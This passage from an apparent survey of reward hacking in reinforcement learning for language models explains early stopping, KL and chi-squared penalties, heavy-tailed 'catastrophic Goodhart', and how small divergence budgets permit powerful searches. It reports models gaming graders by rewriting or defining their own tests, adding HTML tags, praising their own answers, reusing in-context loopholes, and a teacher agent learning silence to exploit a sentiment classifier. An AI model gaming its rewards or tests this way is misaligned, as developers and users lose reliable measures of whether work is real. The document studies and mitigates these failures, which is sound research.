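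The onset of hacking varied even between runs of the same training recipe. When Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used five runs to predict the median onset of five others, the average error was 23.5 percent. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model did better, predicting onset in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3 percent. This is more encouraging than Pan and colleagues' results, but the simulator forecasts the spread of a hack that researchers have already identified and can label.

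True reward may peak well before hacking becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests that it could exploit. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and later fell to 12 percent. The hack rate stayed above 25 percent only from about step 164. Developers who waited for hacking at that level would have stopped training about 60 steps after the peak.

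An early drop in hacking can also be misleading. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small models that tried to rewrite their tests in roughly the first ten training steps and failed. They went back to solving the problems honestly until about step 25, then found a version of the hack that worked. Someone checking the hack rate at step 20 might have concluded that the models had stopped hacking for good.

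A single run can also contain several hacks that start at different times. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in the reward. Models tended to exploit biases about tone and word choice early, and later learned to praise their own answers. Stopping in time to prevent the self-praise may be too late to prevent the hacks involving tone and word choice.

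### Constraining the direction of training

If the peak is hard to find, developers can instead try to keep training from going past it. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the direction in which training moves a network's weights in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of training and found the direction that accounts for most of it. They compared this direction at steps 20 and 80 using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a run without reward hacking and roughly 0.2 less in a run with it. In some layers of the hacking run, it fell below 0.1.

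This drift, as measured, would have come too late to signal when to stop, because the proxy reward in the hacking run had levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. Deng, Huang and colleagues used the idea for prevention instead. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights moved. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along these trusted directions.

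They tested the method on maths problems with a loophole, using a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

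Stopping training exactly at the peak would have kept the 0.505 in the first row, only slightly below the other results. The main benefit of the constraint is therefore that developers don't have to find that peak. With one direction, the model avoided the hack for all 400 steps, but with five or ten it did so for only about 200. The experiment is preliminary, covers a single model, and shows only that these directions excluded this loophole. The constraint would not block a hack that needs the same weight changes as honest work.

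### Finding the peak without seeing true reward

Every method so far uses some information about true reward. Gao and colleagues needed gold scores to fit their curves, and Karwowski and colleagues' rule needs a bound on the proxy's error. The simulator needs labelled hacks, and the trusted directions need clean examples. *EvalStop* (2026) relies on such information explicitly, ending a run when the model's score on a separate benchmark starts to fall. In an illustrative run, the benchmark score peaks about 55 percent of the way through, while the score from the reward model keeps rising.

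The benchmark is also a proxy, so choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score adds some optimization pressure. Picking the best of 50 checkpoints resembles best-of-50 sampling, but with many fewer effective candidates because neighbouring checkpoints are so similar. This adds far less pressure than thousands of training updates. However, this method can't detect a hack that the benchmark also rewards.

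Researchers have looked for warning signs of over-optimization that require less knowledge of the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test that makes controlled changes to a model's answers during training. If changing the formatting affects the score more than damaging the meaning does, the model may be gaming the evaluator. The test can detect only the kinds of gaming that its changes are designed to expose.

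The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate how likely a model is to use a known exploit while the exploit is still rare. Early in training, its estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

Beigi and colleagues had more success with direct questions. They showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. At some checkpoints, the model hacked less than 5 percent of the time but correctly explained most of the hacks in the set. Twenty training steps after such checkpoints, it hacked 37 percent of the time on average. This could give developers time to stop training, but Beigi and colleagues needed the complete tests to build the set of hacked solutions.

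### Abilities that training did not create

Stopping training early, even at the best moment, can only prevent changes that further training would have made. In Prime Intellect's experiment, "whisper" appeared in 84 percent of the stories before training began, so it would have been common even with a limit of zero steps. A pretrained network may likewise have dangerous abilities before this training starts.

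Models can also learn to hack before reinforcement learning begins. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, models first imitated sample solutions, a small share of which contained hacks. Their hack rates on a separate programming test also rose after this imitation, and rose again after reinforcement learning. Capping the number of reinforcement-learning steps would not have prevented the first increase.

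A model may also discover a hack after training, while it is in use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested language models on long series of text games that contained planted loopholes, with the record of earlier games kept in view. Two of the five models never hacked. The other three, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, often needed several games to find a loophole, but after using one, they almost always did so again. Their weights did not change during the games, so no limit on training could have stopped them at that point.

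Further training can suppress a hack without removing the ability behind it. Beigi and colleagues took a checkpoint that hacked 40 percent of the time and trained it on the complete tests for 80 steps, which cut the rate to 3 percent. When they brought back the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Stopping at the peak of true reward would have avoided the hacking, but not all of the learning behind it. By step 47, well before the peak, the model had already improved at judging whether solutions were correct and at predicting what the flawed tests would accept.

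## What does a KL budget limit?

Unlike early stopping, a KL budget limits how far the trained policy can end up from the base policy, however long training takes. Because KL divergence is an average, even a modest budget allows a very large change in the probability of one rare action, and how much harm that causes depends on the proxy's rarest errors.

### The objective and its solution

Developers usually impose the limit as a penalty. They train a policy π to maximize

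E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(y) is the proxy reward for output y, π₀ is the base policy and β is the price of one nat of divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation for language models. Each token (a word or part of a word) incurs a charge of β times the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes it, and the reward for the whole reply usually comes at the end.

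The exact solution, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier, is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is also a shorter proof. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is constant, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals π*.

The next table applies the formula to the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, in which the proxy overrates the rare output C.

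| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 0.89, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.77, 0.00, 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31, 0.00, 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the solution as a comparison between two outputs. The new odds of one against the other are the old odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their proxy rewards. If two outputs have the same proxy reward, their odds don't change, whatever the value of β. For example, if a flawed grader gives full marks both to correct programs and to a hack, and the base policy writes ten correct programs for every hack, the exact solution keeps that ratio of ten to one.

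This helps only if the base policy's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty suppressed hacks. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

### Penalties and hard budgets

Under a hard budget, training maximizes the proxy reward while keeping KL divergence below a set limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty is the Lagrangian form of this problem, so a suitable penalty weight β gives the same policy as a given budget. But that β is right only for one proxy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and if a policy finds a hack with an unusually high reward, that reward can outweigh the penalty.

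Suppose the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, and the base policy takes a certain action once in a million times. If the proxy gives that action a reward of 1 and everything else 0, the optimal policy under the penalty takes it 2.2 percent of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. If the reward for the action is 2, the optimal policy takes it 99.8 percent of the time, at 13.8 nats. A hard budget would cap the divergence regardless of the reward. Some developers approximate a hard budget by adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

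Others loosen the limit by periodically replacing the base policy in the penalty with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each round reached its exact solution, i rounds with penalty β would produce the same policy as one round with penalty β/i. Ten rounds at 0.05 would then produce the policy in the bottom row of the table above, where true reward is well below the base policy's.

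Real training did not follow the formula. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with these resets beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent for a fixed base policy. Lowering β alone could not match the resets. So two procedures with the same exact solution can produce different networks, and a result about that solution may not apply to either network.

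### What ten nats can buy

Suppose the base policy takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions. If a new policy takes it with probability x and scales all its other probabilities down in proportion, the KL divergence is

x · ln(x / 0.000001) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x) / 0.999999).

At x = 0.76, the first term is 0.76 × 13.54 = 10.29 and the second is 0.24 × (−1.43) = −0.34, so the KL divergence is 9.95 nats. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows the disaster in about 76 percent of decisions. A ratio cap of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, also keeps the KL divergence to at most 10 nats, but it limits the disaster to 2.2 percent of decisions.

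Rarer disasters are not much safer under the budget.

| Base probability | Highest probability with a 10-nat budget | Highest probability with a ratio cap of e¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 76% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.0022% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.0000022% |

Taking an action with probability x uses roughly x log(1/p) of the KL budget, where p is the action's probability under the reference policy. Making a disaster a thousand times rarer under that policy divides its maximum probability under a ratio cap by a thousand, but adds only 6.9 nats to the KL budget needed to make the disaster certain.

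A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to make the disaster 76 percent likely, but whether the best policy does so depends on the proxy. It does when the proxy rewards only the disaster. If proxy rewards under the base policy are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the disaster at the very top, the best policy within the same budget makes the disaster about 60,000 times likelier, which raises its probability to 6 percent.

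A KL budget also doesn't restrict where in a reply the change happens. Ten nats spread evenly over 1,000 tokens is 0.01 nats per token, which is barely noticeable. But a policy could use nearly all ten on the first few tokens and then continue much as the base policy would from that unusual beginning.

### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

The disaster above had a bounded reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with no upper limit. It treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a score t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

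Their first theorem shows that if the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an average proxy reward as high as desired and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as desired. The construction raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these scores exceeds t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the base policy's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

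Two tails show the difference when c is 10. The base policy exceeds t with probability 1/t² in the first and e^(−t) in the second, which is light.

| Score t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost with the heavy tail | KL cost with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

The heavy-tailed average rises by about 20 in both rows, and the light-tailed average by about 10. A policy with a heavy-tailed proxy can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by making its hacks rarer and more extreme, but with a light-tailed proxy the divergence required stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that a bounded KL divergence always bounds the average in the light-tailed case.

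Kwa and colleagues then extend the construction to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with nearly zero KL divergence from the base policy must have almost the same average true reward. Its enormous proxy reward is then nearly all error. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the theorem, which shows that the policy gains almost no true reward over the base policy, but not that it does worse.

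The results are much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, its average under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This happens because the weight e^(r/β) in the closed-form solution is the product of a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error, so favouring one does not interfere with favouring the other. If both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, half the KL divergence goes to raising the error. A 10-nat budget then raises average true reward by 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 for a perfect proxy.

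### Thresholds have the same weakness

Changing the decision rule does not avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also analysed an agent that draws from the base policy but keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They suggest this could model a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. The same rule also describes a quantilizer, where a higher threshold corresponds to a smaller q.

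In one theorem, the error is independent of the true reward and has a tail slightly heavier than the basic definition of heavy-tailed requires. The true reward has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold on their sum rises, average true reward falls back to the base policy's average, because a very large sum is most likely due to a very large error, which gives almost no information about quality. In the companion theorem, the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and the true reward has a finite average but no upper limit. Average true reward then grows without limit as the threshold rises.

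The bound on a quantilizer's hidden cost still holds, but the first theorem shows that lowering q can eventually loosen it without further increasing true reward.

### How likely is this in practice?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

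They also searched for token sequences that would get unusually high scores from Starling. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's replies. Using it 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average by only about 0.02. This is far from the low-KL gain in the theorem, because the sequence was extremely unlikely under the base policy and its reward was unremarkable.

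Kwa and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. They could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed proxy rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and in real reward models the errors seem unlikely to be independent of true reward. Gao and colleagues found over-optimization, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true reward depend on each other.

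Errors in the proxy may do harm even if they average zero at every level of true reward. Suppose true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has large random errors for outputs within one standard deviation of the average but no error for other outputs. Selecting hard on the proxy then picks mediocre outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, so average true reward levels off at 1 instead of growing indefinitely.

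The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist near the base policy, but not that training will find them. With a fixed KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both keep growing, which could still raise true reward. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget, because a policy that has used it up may still raise proxy reward by making its existing hacks more extreme without making them more frequent.

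A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed problem, but it can create a new one. If developers limit how negative a stock-trading agent's reward can be, the agent has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

### Penalizing the ratio itself

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so very large ratios add relatively little to it. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the chance of exceeding t to 10/t gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100 whether t is a thousand or a million, so the policy can no longer reduce the divergence by making its hacks rarer.

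The logarithm of the average ratio is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which lies between KL divergence and the logarithm of the ratio cap. Limiting it to 10 nats would limit the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to 15 percent, compared with 76 percent under a KL limit of the same size and 2.2 percent under the ratio cap.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) compares KL and chi-squared penalties for rewards between 0 and R. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy can make an output up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight reduces this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. Limiting chi-squared divergence also limits how much less accurate a reward model becomes on the new policy's outputs. If the model's root-mean-square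 error is 0.01 on the base policy's outputs, its average error under a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 99 is at most 0.1.

They illustrate the difference with four possible answers. In one version, the base policy spends half its probability on an answer worth 0.5, 49 percent on a worthless one, and 0.5 percent on each of two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Neither rare answer appears in the preference data, so a reward model can easily swap their values. If it does, and β is 0.1, the KL solution gives the worthless rare answer 60 percent of the time and averages a true reward of 0.20, which is less than the base policy's 0.26. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces that answer's share to 3 percent and raises the average to 0.47. The best β for KL alone, chosen with hindsight, gives only 0.42.

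*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting any divergence in this family of order greater than 1 also limits the rise in average proxy reward for many heavy-tailed distributions. The result doesn't cover power laws such as the 1/t² tail. When the order is 2, the best policy's probability ratio has the same shape as in inference-time pessimism.

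They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy rewards from a small reward model and scoring its replies with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which exaggerates extreme scores without changing any rankings. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off with penalties of order 2 to 10.

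In a second experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a model to produce token sequences, often nonsense, that exploit a reward model directly. A separate reward model's scores again fell under the KL penalty and levelled off under the order-2 and order-4 penalties. Both experiments used β = 1 throughout, and for the same policy a higher-order divergence is never smaller than a lower-order one, so some of the advantage may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

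### Penalizing change in the states visited

Small changes in behaviour can add up when an agent takes many actions. If an insulin controller gave slightly less insulin than its base policy at every step, each dose would look normal, but the patient's glucose could drift far outside the healthy range, to levels the base policy almost never reaches.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare policies by their *occupancy measure*, the same state-and-action frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues used. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ across the base policy's own states and actions. Measuring gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

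true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. If ρ is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 and the proxy gain is 1.2, the guaranteed gain is zero. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on the choice of actions can provide a guarantee of this kind.

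They compared penalties in five environments with proxies known to be hackable. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best β for each penalty. Higher values are better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
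| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as actions only | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the worst of the hacking, but in glucose control only the occupancy penalties improved on the base policy. The KL and chi-squared occupancy penalties performed similarly, so much of the benefit came from measuring states rather than from the choice of divergence. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalizing occupancy is equivalent to penalizing actions. The distinction should matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

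The theorem requires the true divergence between occupancy measures, which nobody can calculate exactly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it by telling the two policies' behaviour apart. Because the agent trains against this estimate, the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the resulting agents, though the experiments are evidence that the method works. They also needed the true reward to choose the best β.

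### Looking for flat regions

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that a distance penalty limits how much the policy changes, "not the direction of that change". Ackermann and colleagues instead try to influence the direction with a method called *gradient regularization*.

One argument for penalizing large training gradients is that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a slight change to an answer greatly changes its proxy reward. If the true reward changes smoothly, the proxy must be wrong near such a peak. Subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective steers training toward flatter regions. The effect of this penalty can be estimated by calculating the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it and calculating it again. In one experiment, this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent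 generating answers.

Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a KL penalty on chat and school mathematics. They measured chat performance by how often GPT-4.1 Nano judged a model's replies better than reference replies, and mathematics performance by accuracy.

| Task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 3 billion parameters | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
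| Mathematics with rule-based grading, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics with a language model as grader, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The difference was largest where the grader was easiest to exploit. In a similar run with a smaller model and no penalty, the model learned to raise its score with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

The theory behind gradient regularization assumes continuous actions and a particular kind of random policy. Neither assumption holds for a language model choosing tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a region that is flat but wrong. A loophole that earns full reward however the model words it might be such a region. Gradient regularization also sets no limit on distance from the base policy, so it lacks even the weak guarantee that a KL budget provides.

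### Suppressing hacks without suppressing learning

A strong enough KL penalty can stop reward hacking, but it may also stop the policy from learning anything useful. In image generators, He and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by penalizing only about 10 percent of the samples in each batch, those whose proxy reward ranked suspiciously high compared with their scores from two other reward models. They found this enough to prevent hacking, though the method depends on the other reward models not sharing the proxy's mistakes.

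In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model define its own test function and pass it. The training prompt gave the model the role of a programmer. The researchers then tested the model with that prompt and with others, including one that forbade hacking.

| Method | Accuracy, training prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Accuracy, anti-hacking prompt | Hacking, anti-hacking prompt |
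|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0% | 39.3% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% | 44.9% | 0% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the hack, but largely by preventing useful changes to the model. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's under all four test prompts.

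The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' own method. It penalizes divergence only when the model has no special system prompt, which they take to represent its default persona, and leaves the model free to change under the training prompt. They expected this to keep hacking from spreading to other prompts, but it also nearly eliminated hacking under the training prompt. They suggest that protecting the default persona made the model less likely to try the hack during training, so the flawed grader had few hacks to reward.

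The accuracy figures are less certain than the hacking rates. Under the training prompt, accuracy varied between runs by 6.3 points without a penalty and 3.8 points with the new method, so the apparent gains over the ordinary penalty could partly be noise. The experiment also covers only one model and one loophole. If a model happened to find a hack under the training prompt, the new method's penalty would not directly limit how often the model used it there.

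## Can a small budget be enough to switch on a powerful search?

A limit on departure from the base policy restricts a behaviour according to how unlikely it was under that policy, regardless of what it achieves. Suppose an agent's best plan is one particular sequence of 1,000 moves. If the base policy picks every move at random from ten options, making that sequence certain requires a KL divergence of 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,300 nats. Now suppose that in one episode out of 10,000, the base policy instead searches for the best plan, finds it and follows it. Making the same sequence certain then requires at most about 9.2 nats, because only the decision to search adds to the divergence, and the moves that follow from it add nothing.

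"Search for the plan with the highest score" is a short instruction, even if the plan it leads to is long. Under some base policies, anything with a short description uses little of the budget.

### Small quantiles and short outputs

A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ is about as powerful as a perfect optimizer that has only n bits to describe its chosen strategy. The two can differ by a constant number of bits, and establishing the equivalence requires showing that each can do about as well as the other.

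To see that the quantilizer is at least as good, take the best strategy with an n-bit description. Suppose the base distribution gives every such strategy a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, where c is a constant. Then the strategies that score at least as high as the best one, including that strategy itself, have a total probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ therefore never draws a strategy that scores lower than the best n-bit one.

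Suppose a fixed pseudorandom generator produces a numbered list of strategies that resemble independent draws from the base distribution. About one entry in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ of that distribution, and the chance that none of the first 8 × 2ⁿ entries does is about e⁻⁸, or 0.03 percent. An optimizer can therefore almost always name such an entry with n + 3 bits, plus a fixed number of bits that mean "carry out this entry on the list". If the optimizer can choose any output of that length, it does at least as well as a typical draw from the quantilizer.

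The first direction requires the base distribution to assign a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ to a strategy that takes n bits to describe. This condition holds if the base policy runs random computer programs. It may also hold if the base policy acts at random in a rich environment, where a short series of actions could take the agent to a computer and start a program that carries out the rest of the strategy.

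A small budget may not be enough if the base policy is a group of people, who may never do some things that are easy to describe. For example, people might steer a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 built on their behaviour is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimizer with two bits of output, which it uses to pick one of four random samples of what a person might do. However capable the optimizer is, it can't pick something that no person would do. The equivalence is therefore a serious objection to quantilizers only if the base policy gives short programs a real chance of running.

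### Why a learned imitator leaves room for a search

Developers don't have the exact distribution of human behaviour, so they train a network to imitate it. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ideal imitator can assign a meaningful probability to running a search even if the people it learned from would never run one.

Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving low probability to something people do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose people never press a certain button, and the imitator presses it with probability 0.001. The KL divergence of the people's policy from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people's policy.

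The theorem uses an imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computer program able to make predictions. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves its starting weight. Programs gain weight when they assign high probability to what happens next, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

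In the theorem, trusted people take the first actions and the imitator learns from those actions. A second agent then pursues a proxy reward U under a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator. The proof has five steps.

1. Choose an event E that has never happened, such as the step count reaching a certain round number.
2. Take any program in the imitator's collection and add a clause to it. Until E happens, the program predicts as before. Afterwards, it searches for a policy whose expected proxy reward exceeds v and predicts that policy's actions. The target v can be anything below the highest achievable value.
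3. The clause adds at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(N) + d bits. Here N is a number that tells the search when to stop, and d is the length of the code for the search itself. (N is v times the probability the imitator gave to the history so far.)
4. Until E happens, the original and modified programs make identical predictions, so the human data can't favour one over the other. The modified program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
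5. Every program in the collection has a modified version like this. When E first happens, the modified versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight, and all of them predict the actions of the search.

Switching to the search therefore takes at most Δ bits (0.69Δ nats), about half the bound in the theorem's statement. If near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous, a budget of this size allows a dangerous policy.

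A ratio cap does not solve this problem, although it restrains rare disasters much better than a KL budget does. The last step of the proof shows that the search policy makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so a ratio cap of 2^Δ would also allow the switch. Cohen and colleagues also considered *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes. They found it worse than KL divergence, because under such a limit only the actions that are best for the proxy become more likely, even if the base policy imitates people perfectly.

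### How large is the price?

Cohen and colleagues don't calculate Δ, which depends on the programming language. They describe d as small, with enough code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. But even 100 characters of ordinary code, at 8 bits each, take up 800 bits, or about 555 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't show that 10 nats would be enough, but it does show that the budget needed need not grow with every move in the plan, as it would if each move used up part of the budget separately.

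An agent can also save its budget until it needs it. KL divergence over a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so an agent that copies the imitator until E happens still has its full budget at that point. This works as long as the task isn't urgent.

More human data raises the budget needed to switch on a powerful search only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "the step count reaches T", where T has a short description.

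There are always fairly simple events of this kind nearby, even though the simplest one might be too far in the future to matter. For example, the step count reaches a new power of two at least once every time it doubles, and describing that event mostly means giving the exponent. Between a million steps and a trillion, the exponent rises from about 20 to about 40, which takes one more binary digit to write. A million times more data would therefore increase the budget needed for this switch by only about 0.7 nats. Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

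### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent they trained wrote the teacher's lines. The base model of Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's lines and was also the agent's base policy. A separate classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

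The researchers first tried a fixed penalty on KL divergence per token. A low penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a high one kept the agent from learning at all. They then built a hard KL budget into the agent's network. For each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's own probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount. They trained three agents with 20 nats per episode and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

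With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing back, and the classifier rated its empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns use very few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one episode. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, but staying silent after that used little, because Mixtral gave a high probability to continuing the pattern. The teacher also used some of the budget once to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns.

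A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to adopt the new spacing or keep both sides silent throughout, but the agent still used almost all of it to move toward silence.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the transcript from the more heavily optimized teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
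| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

More optimization made the teacher's behaviour both worse and simpler. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations features a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral while moving more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. They did not measure the agent's distance from those people.

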